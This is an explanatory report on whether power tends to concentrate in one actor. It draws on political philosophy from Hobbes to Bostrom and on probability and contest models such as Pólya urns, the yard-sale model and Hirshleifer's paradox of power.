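# Does Power Accumulate Until One Actor Holds It All?

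## What is the claim that power feeds on itself?

Power is self-reinforcing if having more of it helps one gain it faster. A king with a large army can seize land, and the taxes from that land pay for a larger army. A rich firm can buy a competitor and then use the competitor's profits to buy another. Writers on politics have noted this tendency since at least the seventeenth century, and many have feared where it leads. If nothing interrupts the process, one person, organisation or country may end up holding all the power.

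An invented example shows how the argument works. Four towns, A, B, C and D, can each field 100 soldiers. A takes B by surprise, loses nobody, and enrols half of B's soldiers while the rest scatter. A now has 150 soldiers against C's 100, so its next war will be easier than its first. C and D could still stop A by joining forces, since together they have 200. If they don't, and A takes C in the same way, A will have 200 soldiers against D's 100, and D will have no ally left.

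The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the rise of Rome in much this way in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752). He wrote that the Romans never met a general alliance against them and so could subdue their neighbours one after another. When Hannibal of Carthage invaded Italy, Philip of Macedon stayed neutral until he saw Hannibal winning. Rhodes and the Achaean republic, both famous for prudence, later helped Rome against Philip. Hume found one ruler who understood the danger, Hiero of Syracuse, who was an ally of Rome but sent help to Carthage because its fall would leave nobody able to oppose the Romans.

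### Terms

In this report, power means the ability to get one's way despite resistance, whether that ability rests on force, wealth, office or technology. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, taken from the sociologist Max Weber. Other writers define power by what an actor holds. Hazem's *The Problem of the Concentration of Power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, equates it with control of resources. Resources are easier to count, and most of the evidence on this subject counts soldiers, money or votes. But these counts can mislead, because a country with twice its neighbour's income may be unable to make that neighbour do anything if the neighbour has nuclear weapons. One reader of Hazem's post fairly complained that such discussions lack an operational definition of power, and nobody has a unit for measuring it.

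An actor's share of power is its power relative to everyone else's. Measured in soldiers, town A's share of the total rose from 25 percent to 43 percent to 67 percent. An actor can grow while its share falls, as a country does when its income doubles while the world's income triples. Increasing returns are gains that rise more than proportionally with what an actor already holds, so the leader's share goes up.

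Single-actor dominance is a state in which one person, organisation or country can overrule all the others combined. Town A became dominant when it took C, even though D was still free, so an actor can be dominant while others still have some power. Hegemony is the dominance of one state over a whole region or system of states, and a hegemon in one region may face equals elsewhere. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. An actor could have such a lead and choose not to use it, or lose it before acting.

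A terminal state is one that a process reaches and then does not leave. Stead and Hobbs include a similar condition in their definition of extreme power concentration, which requires the majority to lose its power in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Many writers call this condition lock-in. It is safer to distinguish lock-in from dominance, because evidence that actors rise to the top is not evidence that they stay there.

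Bostrom's other term is the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. This is a stricter condition than single-actor dominance, because a country that can overrule all the others this year might be unable to prevent a rival from rising over the next fifty years.

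A singleton can take many forms. Bostrom counts a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. A singleton could contain groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and could confine itself to keeping the peace. So a trend towards one top authority would not by itself be a trend towards tyranny. The idea of a benign singleton is old. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant held that states ought in reason to give up their lawless freedom and form a world republic, though he expected them to refuse and settle for an alliance. Bostrom worries that a singleton that went bad would lack the usual correctives. It would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live.

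A coalition that can overrule everyone else is not yet a single actor. Three states with 25, 20 and 15 percent of the world's power outweigh the remaining 40 percent, but the strongest of them still faces 75 percent if its partners join the rest against it. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, the tenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes distinguished a commonwealth, whose combined strength depends on the will of one person or body, from a faction or league, whose strength depends on the will of each member. Members of a league can leave it. The Athenians, as Hume recalled, backed Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won a great victory at Leuctra, and then went over to the Spartans. A coalition becomes one actor when its members can no longer leave or withhold their strength.

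States and firms also consist of people who could withhold their support. Hume, in *Essays Moral, Political and Literary*, observed that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Stead and Hobbs say that a modern head of state most needs the support of army chiefs, intelligence services and senior officials, and that the head of a company most needs the support of the board and senior executives. So "one country dominates the world" and "one person dominates the world" are separate claims, and proving one leaves most of the other still to be proved.

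### Four claims in one

The argument that one actor will eventually hold all power has four parts, and any of them can be false even if the earlier ones are true.

1. More power makes further gains easier.
2. The advantage is large enough to raise the leader's share, and not only its total.
3. Nothing halts the rise before one actor dominates.
4. Once one actor dominates, that state does not end.

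Power can make further gains easier without increasing an actor's share of the total. Suppose two actors hold 60 and 40 units of power and both grow by 5 percent a year. After a year they have 63 and 42. The leader gains more each year than the follower, and the gap has widened from 20 to 21, but the shares are still 60 and 40 percent and will stay the same as long as both grow at the same rate. The leader's share rises only if its percentage growth rate is higher than the follower's. People often confuse easier gains with a rising share. Hazem does so when he traces the concentration of power to growth in proportion to what an actor has already accumulated, which is exponential growth.

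A rising share can also level off. Town A got past one half only because C and D failed to combine. When weaker actors combine or arm to stop the strongest from dominating them, political scientists call it balancing. This is the best-known reason a leader's share might stop rising at, say, 40 percent. The cost of holding distant territory may have the same effect. An actor may also reach the top and then fall. Alexander the Great conquered the Persian empire, but on his death his generals divided his conquests. When one of them, Antigonus, tried to reunite the territory, the others combined and beat him at Ipsus.

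Because all four parts must hold, confidence in the conclusion should be lower than confidence in any one of them. Someone who gives each part a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier parts are true, should give the conclusion only a 24 percent chance. That assumption matters because a technology that made gains easier might also make balancing harder and revolt impossible. The later parts would then be much more likely given the earlier ones.

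An argument that small steps lead to a terrible end is a slippery slope argument. Logic textbooks often list these among the fallacies, because people can assert that each step leads to the next without giving reasons. Some slippery slope arguments rest only on resemblance, so that if you permit one thing, consistency requires you to permit another like it. The argument about power concerns cause and effect, since each gain changes the conditions of the next contest. When A took C, it added fifty soldiers to its own army and also removed the only ally D could have had. Calling this a slippery slope doesn't settle whether the argument is right. That depends on whether gains in fact change conditions in this way, and by enough, which is a matter for theory and history, and the answer may well differ between wars, elections and markets.

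### The idea from Hobbes to Bostrom

In the tenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gave one of his two reasons why power should grow, which is that having power makes people better able to gain more. Riches, reputation and friends are means of getting more of the same. Even a reputation for power is power, because people who need protection attach themselves to whoever seems able to give it. Hobbes therefore compared power to fame, "increasing as it proceeds", and to heavy bodies, which go faster the further they fall. The second comparison fits the idea that gains get easier, but it doesn't show that anyone's share of power will grow, since heavy bodies all speed up alike and none overtakes the others. Hobbes also noticed that wealth without generosity works against its owner, because it exposes him to envy and brings him no defenders.

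In *Leviathan*, Hobbes attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that lasts as long as they live. He argues that this is mainly because a man cannot be sure of keeping the power he has without acquiring more, rather than because of greed. He applies this even to kings, who have the most power and still try to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad. If he is right, even an actor with modest aims would keep expanding. Yet in the same passage he says that kings who feel secure turn to fame, to ease and pleasure, or to flattery. A few paragraphs later, he says that fear of oppression drives people to strike first or "to seek aid by society", which is the beginning of balancing.

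Hume took up the matter a century later, when Europeans feared "universal monarchy", one ruler over the whole continent. He accepted that strong states try to expand but thought they usually fail. He wrote that in Greece every prevailing power was sure to meet a confederacy against it, often of its former friends. He traced this to the same envy or prudence that led the Athenians to banish any citizen who grew too prominent. Rome was the exception he had to explain. Charles V, the sixteenth-century emperor, united so many crowns that his neighbours feared for their independence, but Hume thought his scattered dominions were more likely to decay by themselves than to overcome the resistance.

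Hume also denied that a universal monarchy could last. He argued that as the frontier moves away from the capital, the nobles prefer to stay at court, the state hires foreign mercenaries to fight in their place, and the mercenaries turn on the ruler as soon as someone offers better pay. He wrote that the downfall of such monarchies "never can be very distant from their establishment". Rome also fits this argument poorly, because its empire in the west lasted some six centuries after the final defeat of Carthage.

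Kant agreed with Hobbes about the motive for seeking power, but like Hume he doubted that one state could hold it all for long. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that every state, or its ruler, would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the world, but that differences of language and religion keep peoples apart. If one power did absorb the rest, its laws would weaken as its territory grew, and the resulting "soulless despotism" would collapse into anarchy. Kant wanted peace to come from a balance among vigorous competitors instead. His argument that such an empire could not last, like Hume's, depends on the difficulty of governing at a distance through people who may not obey. That difficulty was real in the eighteenth century, but better communications or more obedient soldiers would weaken the argument.

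Robert Michels moved the argument from empires to organisations. In *Political Parties* (1911), he used the case of the German Social Democratic Party, which had democratic principles and to which he had belonged from 1902 to 1907. Michels argued that ten thousand members cannot meet and decide everything, so they appoint delegates. The delegates learn the law, procedure and public speaking that the work demands, while the members are busy with their own jobs and do not learn these skills. Before long the members cannot replace their delegates without harming themselves, and the delegates know it. When a member of an early German workers' association proposed a change to its rules in 1864, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to resign, and the association expelled the member. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament gave up their seats in a quarrel with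 the party's rank and file, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", which became known as the iron law of oligarchy, or rule by a few. He allowed that members need leaders but can replace them, and that ambitious newcomers constantly threaten the old leaders, who often hold them off by making a show of obeying the members. He compared democratic movements to successive waves that break on the same shoal, probably without end. In his account, a few people always rule, but who they are can change, which falls well short of one person holding everything. "Iron" may also be too strong. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that professional officials at least tend to take over large parties.

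The American sociologist Robert Merton found a similar pattern in science. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) draws on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who told her repeatedly that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and for discoveries that several people make independently. Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. Credit feeds on itself because it brings better facilities, which make further discoveries easier. Merton also described a "ratchet" effect, in which eminent scientists seldom sink much below the level they have reached, although newcomers may overtake them.

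Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton added an example from the biologists Lewontin and Hubby, who published two papers back to back and alternated the order of their names. Other scientists cited the first paper about 310 times and the second, which listed the better-known Lewontin first, about 525 times. The difference is only suggestive, because the first paper described a method and the second its results, and readers may have wanted the results. More usefully, Merton pointed out that the verse, taken literally, implies inequality that grows without bound, which scientists do not see. He wrote that gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". Around 5 or 6 percent of the scientists who publish at all produce about half of the papers in their field, which is very unequal but still far from one scientist producing them all.

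Bostrom, by contrast, judged it more likely than not that the process runs to the end. His singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons is that an agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up, which is this section's argument applied to technology. Another is the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This trend supports the claim that power feeds on itself less than it seems to, because people can also build larger organisations by agreement. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which Bostrom cites as attempts at limited world government, arose from the shock of two world wars rather than from one state's conquests. Bostrom also disagrees with Hume and Kant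 about permanence. He thinks surveillance and other security technologies might let a singleton suppress every internal challenge, which would make it "perpetually stable".

Rose Hadshar restated the worry for a general audience in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), written for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which problems to work on. She fears that a small number of people who control advanced AI could come to make all the important decisions about the future. She expects such a concentration to reinforce itself, because those in power would try to entrench themselves further and could use their AI advantage to do it. She also stresses that one kind of power leads to another. Controlling a government or a leading company makes it easier to gather wealth and shape what people hear, wealth buys political influence, and a public that cannot tell what is going on is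 less able to resist.

Hadshar also makes clear that this is far off. By her figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Walmart, which has the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion, or about 0.6 percent of a world GDP of $110 trillion. Even that overstates its share, since revenue includes what a shop pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each producer adds. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, though almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men have around $1 trillion between them. Still, 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution, not even the most powerful government in the world, makes all the important decisions today. A group that seized that government might still be far from holding all power.

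## When does a lead grow, and when does it merely persist?

Even if the strong gain more, one actor ends up with everything only under certain conditions. A simple model from probability theory shows what those conditions are. Several actors each hold some number of units, which might be soldiers, customers or provinces. New units arrive one at a time, and each goes to an actor at random, with a probability proportional to n^p, where n is the number of units the actor already has. Mathematicians call this the balls-and-bins model. *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, by Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, is motivated by markets. Someone choosing between two messaging services that don't work together will tend to prefer the one with more users, and the exponent p measures how strong that preference is.

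Suppose two actors hold 60 and 40 units. At p = 1 the leader's chance of getting the next unit is 60/100, or 60 percent. At p = 2 it is 60² / (60² + 40²), which is 3,600 out of 5,200, or 69 percent. At p = 0.5 the weights are the square roots of the holdings, and the chance is about 55 percent. The leader is more likely than its rival to get the next unit in all three cases, but its share rises on average only if that chance is higher than the 60 percent it already has. On average, then, its share rises at p = 2, stays the same at p = 1 and falls at p = 0.5. Returns are therefore proportional at p = 1, as they were for the two actors who both grew by 5 percent a year, and increasing only when p is above 1.

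| Exponent p | Leader's chance of the next unit at 60 to 40 | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 55% at p = 0.5 | Shares even out, and the lead keeps changing hands |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 58% at p = 0.75 | Shares even out, but one actor eventually leads for good |
| 1 | 60% | Shares settle at a random split |
| Above 1 | 69% at p = 2 | After some finite time, one actor gets every new unit |

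### Leads that persist without growing

When p is below 1, shares converge to equality however unequal they were at the start. But when p is between 0.5 and 1, one actor still ends up permanently ahead, and its lead in units keeps growing. At p = 0.75, two actors who start with 55 and 45 units will typically have about 840 and 760 by the time there are 1,600 units in total. The lead has grown from 10 units to 80, but the leader's share has fallen from 55 to 52.5 percent.

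At p = 0.5 or less, the follower is certain to overtake eventually, but this may take a long time. In *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, Oliveira calculated how long a clear leader can expect to stay ahead. At p = 0.25, that time grows with the cube of the starting number of units, so doubling both holdings makes it about eight times as long. At p = 0.5, it grows exponentially. Oliveira's lesson for economics was that a product can lead for a long time in a market with no tendency towards monopoly. For states too, a long period of leadership is weak evidence that power brings increasing returns.

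The case p = 1 is Pólya's urn, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923. Each actor's share settles down, but at a random level. If two actors start with one unit each, every final split is equally likely. If they start with 60 and 40, the leader's final share averages 60 percent and falls between about 50 and 70 percent 19 times out of 20. Early units matter most because each new unit is a smaller part of the total than the last. Janson (2025) showed in *A note on Pólya urns* that an actor who starts ahead has a positive chance of staying ahead forever.

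### Why one actor can get everything

Above p = 1 the result is much stronger than a rising share. From some moment on, the loser gets nothing more.

In a version without chance, each actor grows at a rate equal to the square of what it holds. An actor that starts at x has 1/(1/x − t) units at time t, which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/x. The leader, who starts at 60, reaches infinity at t = 1/60. At that moment the follower, who started at 40, has 1/(1/40 − 1/60), or 120 units. The follower has tripled its holding but ends with a negligible share. This growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises.

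The random model works in the same way, and the argument covers any rule for the weights. If an actor with n units has weight f(n), then one actor gets all but finitely many of the units if and only if the sum 1/f(1) + 1/f(2) + 1/f(3) + … is finite. In the proof, which goes back to Rubin, each actor has its own clock, which rings whenever that actor gains a unit. The average wait with n units is 1/f(n), and if the waits are exponentially distributed, the order of the rings reproduces the model exactly. At p = 2 the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so each actor's clock rings infinitely often in a finite time. The two clocks almost surely finish at different moments, and the actor whose clock would finish second keeps only the units it had when the first clock finished. At p = 1 the average waits 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so neither clock ever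 finishes and both actors keep gaining.

Iyer (2024), in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes*, proved that a lasting leader emerges if and only if a related sum, 1/f(1)² + 1/f(2)² + …, converges, even when the weights are themselves random. Each term measures how much randomness one more wait adds to the gap between the two clocks. If the total is finite, the order eventually settles. Otherwise, the lead switches back and forth forever. With f(n) = nᵖ, the sum converges when p is above 0.5, which gives the table's first dividing line.

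*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) studies a narrow band between proportional growth and outright monopoly, where weights are only slightly steeper than proportional, such as n times the logarithm of n. The winner's share still tends to 100 percent, but the losers never stop gaining units, an outcome the paper calls weak monopoly. For power, this is nearly as bad as outright monopoly, since an actor with 99.9 percent can overrule the rest even if they are still growing.

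No actor can have infinitely many soldiers. Iyer notes that companies' total wealth may also have a cap, so what matters is how they compare before the resources run out. A p above 1 is therefore dangerous only if the leader gets far enough ahead in the time and space available.

### How soon the winner is settled

At p = 2, two actors who start with one unit each and follow the same rule have an equal chance of gaining the first new unit. Whoever gets it has a 4 in 5 chance of getting the next one and, if they keep winning, a 9 in 10 chance and then a 16 in 17 chance. The product of all these chances, including the first 1/2, is the probability that a given actor takes every new unit. Drinea and colleagues give this product for any p, and at p = 2 it equals π/sinh π, or about 27 percent. Since either actor could be the one who takes every unit, the other gains nothing in about 54 percent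 of such contests.

Luck matters less when holdings are larger. *A Scaling Result for Explosive Processes* (Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Spencer, 2004) gives a formula for the leader's chance of ending up with the monopoly. Let a be the average of the two holdings, d the leader's excess over that average, and λ = d/√a. When a is large, the chance is close to Φ(λ√(4p − 2)), where p is the strength of the feedback and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For 110 units against 90, a is 100, d is 10 and λ is 1, so at p = 2 the chance is Φ(√6), or 99.3 percent. It falls to 89 percent for a lead of 105 to 95, and to 60 percent for 101 to 99. With weaker feedback, at p = 1.5, the leader with 110 units still wins nearly 98 percent of the time.

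Because the formula divides the lead by the square root of the holdings, a given share gives the leader a better chance of winning late in a contest than early. With 11 units against 9, the leader also has 55 percent, but its chance of winning is only about 78 percent. Early on, luck or a small intervention can still change who ends up with everything.

Even when one actor is nearly certain to win, it may take a very long time to pull away. Oliveira and Spencer found in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that the chance that the loser still has a sizeable share after n units shrinks like n raised to the power 1 − p. At p = 2, ten times as many units make an undecided contest ten times less likely. At p = 1.1, it takes about a thousand times as many units to halve the chance. We can infer little about any actual century from a guarantee on that scale. Once there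 is a clear leader, though, the lead tends to persist. They also found that with many units in play, an actor with 52 percent will almost never fall back even to 51.

All of this assumes that units arrive one at a time. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (Sidorova, 2018) lets them arrive in batches. If each unit in a batch is allocated independently, p = 1 never produces dominance, however large the batches. But Sidorova also recounts an older result for batches that go entirely to one actor. If every batch equals a tenth of everything that already exists, and each actor's chance of winning it equals its current share, one actor's share tends to 100 percent even without increasing returns. Dominance therefore depends on the size of the prizes as well as on p. War often resembles this case more than the single-unit model, since a victory can transfer a whole province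 or country at once.

### Fair bets that end with one owner

The yard-sale model shows the effect of stakes most clearly. Chakraborti proposed it in 2002, and the science writer Brian Hayes named it. Total wealth is fixed. At each step, two randomly chosen people toss a fair coin, and the winner takes from the loser a fixed fraction of the *poorer* person's wealth. Because the coin is fair, neither gains on average.

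Suppose the richer person has 90, the poorer person has 10, and each bet is 20 percent of the poorer person's current wealth. If the poorer person wins and then loses, their wealth rises to 12 and then falls to 9.6. If they lose and then win, it falls to 8 and then rises to 9.6. Either way, 0.4 has moved to the richer person. The bets are still fair, because two wins would bring the poorer person to 14.4, and the four equally likely results average 10. But three of those four results are below 10, and the average stays at 10 only because of a lucky run that becomes rarer the longer the game goes on. The richer person risks a much smaller fraction of their wealth and so can survive a longer string of losses, as Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues put it in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015).

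*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that one person ends up with everything, however many people take part. It measures concentration by adding the squares of everyone's shares of the wealth, as antitrust authorities do with market shares. A fair bet for an amount w raises this sum by 2w² on average. The sum cannot exceed 1, so the stakes must shrink towards zero. Because any two people may meet and the stakes are always a fraction of the poorer party's wealth, this can happen only if the wealth of all but one person also shrinks towards zero. Each person's chance of ending up with everything equals their starting share. Someone who starts with 60 percent of the wealth has a 60 percent chance of getting all of it, whereas in Pólya's urn they would expect to keep roughly 60 percent.

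Wealth concentrates here because of how the stakes are set. If the loser instead paid a fraction of their *own* wealth, the rich would have far more to lose, and *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains that wealth would then settle into a stable distribution. Researchers call this version "theft and fraud", according to *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023). No rich person would agree to such bets with a poor one, but the rich are willing to accept the stakes that concentrate wealth.

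*Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012) describes a range of odds that favour the poor but still leave one person with everything. Smaller stakes help protect the poorer party by reducing the advantage it needs. To escape ruin, it must win more than about 55 percent of the bets when the stakes are 20 percent of its wealth, and more than 63 percent when they are half.

Redistribution stops the process more reliably. Börgers and Greengard point out that taxing a fixed fraction of everyone's wealth after each bet and dividing the proceeds equally prevents total concentration, however small the tax, because everyone always receives something. But the guaranteed amount can be very small. For example, a 1 percent tax among 100 people guarantees each of them only 0.01 percent of all wealth.

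A small tax is not enough to prevent dominance if the rich also have better odds. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang, 2016) gives the richer party an edge, of strength ζ, that grows with the difference in wealth, and redistributes wealth at rate τ. The richest holder's share, c, grows at a percentage rate of ζ(1 − c) − τ. The term 1 − c is there because the holder can only win what others still have. As c rises, there is less left to win, while the tax takes the same fraction as before, so growth stops short of total ownership, at c = 1 − τ/ζ. If the edge is twice as strong as redistribution, the richest holder ends with half of all wealth, and if it is four times as strong, with 75 percent. If redistribution is at least as strong as the edge, no single holder keeps a noticeable share in a large population.

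The outcome also depends on how the richer party's advantage varies with the gap in wealth. In earlier work by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer party had the same edge however small the gap, and the outcome jumped straight from a spread of wealth to a single owner, with no intermediate state in which a large holder coexists with the rest. Börgers and Greengard call the yard-sale model a caricature, and only data on real fortunes can show how much of it applies. The model does demonstrate that wealth can concentrate without anyone having greater skill or better odds.

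### Newcomers, losses and differences in ability

So far, the balls-and-bins model has had a fixed set of actors who are equally able and never lose anything. Relaxing each of these assumptions changes the results, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

Newcomers weaken concentration most when returns are proportional (p = 1). Suppose one new unit in ten founds a new actor and the rest go to existing ones. At p = 1, an incumbent gains, on average, slightly less than its share of each new unit, so its share dwindles towards zero, though the total must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. *Modeling trend progression through an extension of the Polya Urn Process* (2015) gives a power law for the resulting sizes, with a great many small actors and a few huge ones. Doubling the size cuts the number of actors by a factor of a little over four. Above p = 1, *On a preferential attachment and generalized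 Pólya's urn model* (2012) reports that one actor comes to dominate despite the newcomers. Newcomers keep only the one unit in ten that founds them, which leaves the dominant actor with up to 90 percent.

Losses can leave one actor holding everything, even when neither side has an advantage. Decay would wear down the largest holder if large holdings decayed faster than small ones. But suppose the total stays at 100 units, and at every step one randomly chosen unit is lost and a new one goes to an actor in proportion to its holding. The split wanders up and down until one actor reaches zero, after which it can't gain any new units. From 60 and 40 this takes several thousand steps on average, and the leader has a 60 percent chance of ending up with everything. Pólya's urn avoids this outcome only because its total keeps growing, so each new unit changes the split less. An economy or a map that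 has stopped growing lacks that protection.

When new actors keep arriving, a permanent lead can fall far short of dominance. Thörnblad (2015), in *The dominating colour of an infinite Pólya urn model*, studied an urn in which gains are more frequent than losses and each loss creates a newcomer. One actor eventually becomes the largest and stays the largest, but the number of actors keeps growing.

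The effect of a difference in ability depends strongly on p. Gottfried and Grosskinsky multiply each actor's weight by a fixed ability α, and find that below p = 1 the long-run shares are proportional to α raised to the power 1/(1 − p). If one of two actors is 10 percent more able, its long-run share is 52 percent at p = 0, 55 percent at p = 0.5 and 72 percent at p = 0.9. At p = 1 its share tends to 100 percent, however far behind it started. Both actors then grow exponentially but at different rates, so a lasting difference in growth rates can produce dominance without increasing returns. Above p = 1 the outcome again depends on luck and the starting position, and the less able actor may win.

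If the strongest actor leads because of a lasting advantage in ability, handicapping it once will do little good, since it will regain its lead. If it leads because of increasing returns, a single well-timed setback could let another actor win the whole contest.

Barriers between arenas can also prevent a single winner. *The phase transition for domination in two interacting urns with power reinforcement* (2026) studies two urns that sometimes draw according to their combined contents and otherwise each according to its own. If this link is weak enough, a different colour can prevail in each urn, which disproves the conjecture that any link, however weak, would end in a monopoly when p is above 1. Similarly, two regions with little contact could each have their own hegemon.

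### The exponent is not a constant of nature

These theorems all assume a known p, but nobody knows p for armies or governments. Gottfried and Grosskinsky concede that such feedback functions "can barely be measured in real systems". Even a good estimate from the past might not apply later, since a new weapon or means of communication could change how much an existing lead helps.

The more serious problem is that an actor's weight in these models depends only on its own holding, while in a real conflict it depends on what everyone does. In the four-town example, when A had 150 soldiers and C and D had 100 each, A held 43 percent of the total. At p = 2, if the three compete separately, A's chance of the next gain is 150² / (150² + 100² + 100²), or 53 percent, so its share should rise. If C and D fight as one force of 200, A's chance falls to 150² / (150² + 200²), or 36 percent, and its share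 should shrink. The number of soldiers and p are the same in both cases, but increasing returns now favour the alliance because it is the larger force.

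## Does winning one conflict make the next easier to win?

Real contenders choose how much of their resources to commit to a fight, unlike the actors in the balls-and-bins model, who make no decisions. A winner who relaxes may lose the next round to a loser who tries harder. Whether one victory makes the next easier therefore depends on how reliably the stronger side wins and on how both sides respond to being ahead or behind.

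### From strength to the chance of winning

Economists use a contest success function to convert the contenders' strengths into each one's chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock, who studied competition for political favours, used what is now called the ratio form. If two sides commit forces C₁ and C₂, the first wins with probability C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ). This is the balls-and-bins formula with m in place of p. The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how much superior strength affects the outcome. When m is close to zero, the fight is nearly a coin toss, and when m is very large, the bigger force almost always wins.

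The American economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989). He made the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two forces, as 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C₁ − C₂))), where k has the same role as m. The two forms can give the same odds for one battle and different odds for the next.

| Forces | Stronger side's chance, ratio form (m = 2) | Stronger side's chance, difference form (k = 0.04) |
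|---|---|---|
| 60 against 40 | 69% | 69% |
| 120 against 80 | 69% | 83% |
| 120 against 100 | 59% | 69% |
| 100 against 0 | 100% | 98% |

As the last row shows, a side that commits nothing under the ratio form loses everything to any opponent who commits something, so nobody ever gives up. Under the difference form it keeps a small chance of winning, or a small share of the prize, so surrender can be sensible. Hirshleifer thought the difference form more realistic where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted, since finding and carrying off all the spoils takes effort even when nobody resists. In one of his examples, with k at 0.04, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66, and the other commits nothing but still keeps 6.7 percent of the prize.

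### Why the poorer side may fight harder

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer contenders often improve their position, because it is rational for them to put a larger part of their resources into fighting. This is a paradox because one might expect the strong to grow stronger and the weak weaker.

Suppose two sides have 60 and 40 units, and each divides its units between production and fighting. Whatever they produce goes into a common pot, which they split by the ratio form with m = 1. Given what the other does, each side does best by putting 25 units into fighting. They choose the same number because both want a larger share of the same pot, and each unit either side moves into fighting shrinks that pot by one unit. But 25 units is 42 percent of what the richer side has and 63 percent of what the poorer side has. The pot holds the remaining 50 units, and each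 side takes 25. The richer side has lost its whole advantage, and the two have put half of their combined resources into fighting.

The richer side gains ground only if conflict is decisive enough. If the two sides start with 80 and 20 units, the poorer side can't match its rival and puts everything into fighting. The richer side gets 55 percent of the pot when m, the decisiveness of conflict, is 1, and 70 percent when m is 2. At m = 4 it gets 85 percent, more than the 80 percent it started with. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the theory in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox of power, in which the poorer side gains on the richer.

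In these examples the two sides fight over what they produce, and neither can take the other's original resources. If they fight over the resources themselves, such as land or mines, whatever a side wins in one round helps it in the next. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) studied this case. By anarchy Hirshleifer meant a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples included the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and bull elephant seals. He argued that anarchy can be orderly and lasting, but only if fighting is not too decisive and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a hierarchy or to formless disorder.

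A lead compounds from round to round when decisiveness, m, is above 1, the same threshold as in the balls-and-bins model. For example, if m = 2 and both sides always commit the same fraction of what they hold, a lead of 60 to 40 becomes 69 to 31 after one round, 84 to 16 after two, and 96 to 4 after three.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, points out that this limit applies to contenders who act as one person. Each member of a group would rather leave the fighting to someone else. When he accounted for this, rivalry between groups stayed stable above m = 1 too, though it became easier to upset as decisiveness rose. Free-riding within a strong group may therefore help protect its neighbours.

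### Power as an asset that needs upkeep

Fighting effort in the 1991 model lasts for one round. Armies, party machines and political connections last longer, but they decay unless someone maintains them. Papazyan (2025) models this kind of lasting power in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*. N family lines compete in every generation for a prize, such as public money or favourable policies. Each generation inherits its predecessor's power, loses some of it to decay and decides how much to rebuild. Building power faster costs more per unit, and no family line can hold more than a fixed maximum. The chance of winning follows the difference form, with λ in place of k.

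Under this formula, a little more power raises a contender's chance of winning at the rate λq(1 − q), where q is its current chance. Extra power therefore helps most in an even contest, where q is one half, and its effect falls towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1. At λ = 4, the rate is 1 when q is 50 percent and 0.36 when q is 10 or 90 percent.

Closely matched contenders therefore all keep building. Because building fast is expensive, none pulls ahead, and they all become stronger while their shares stay the same. Economists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who says one must run just to stay in the same place.

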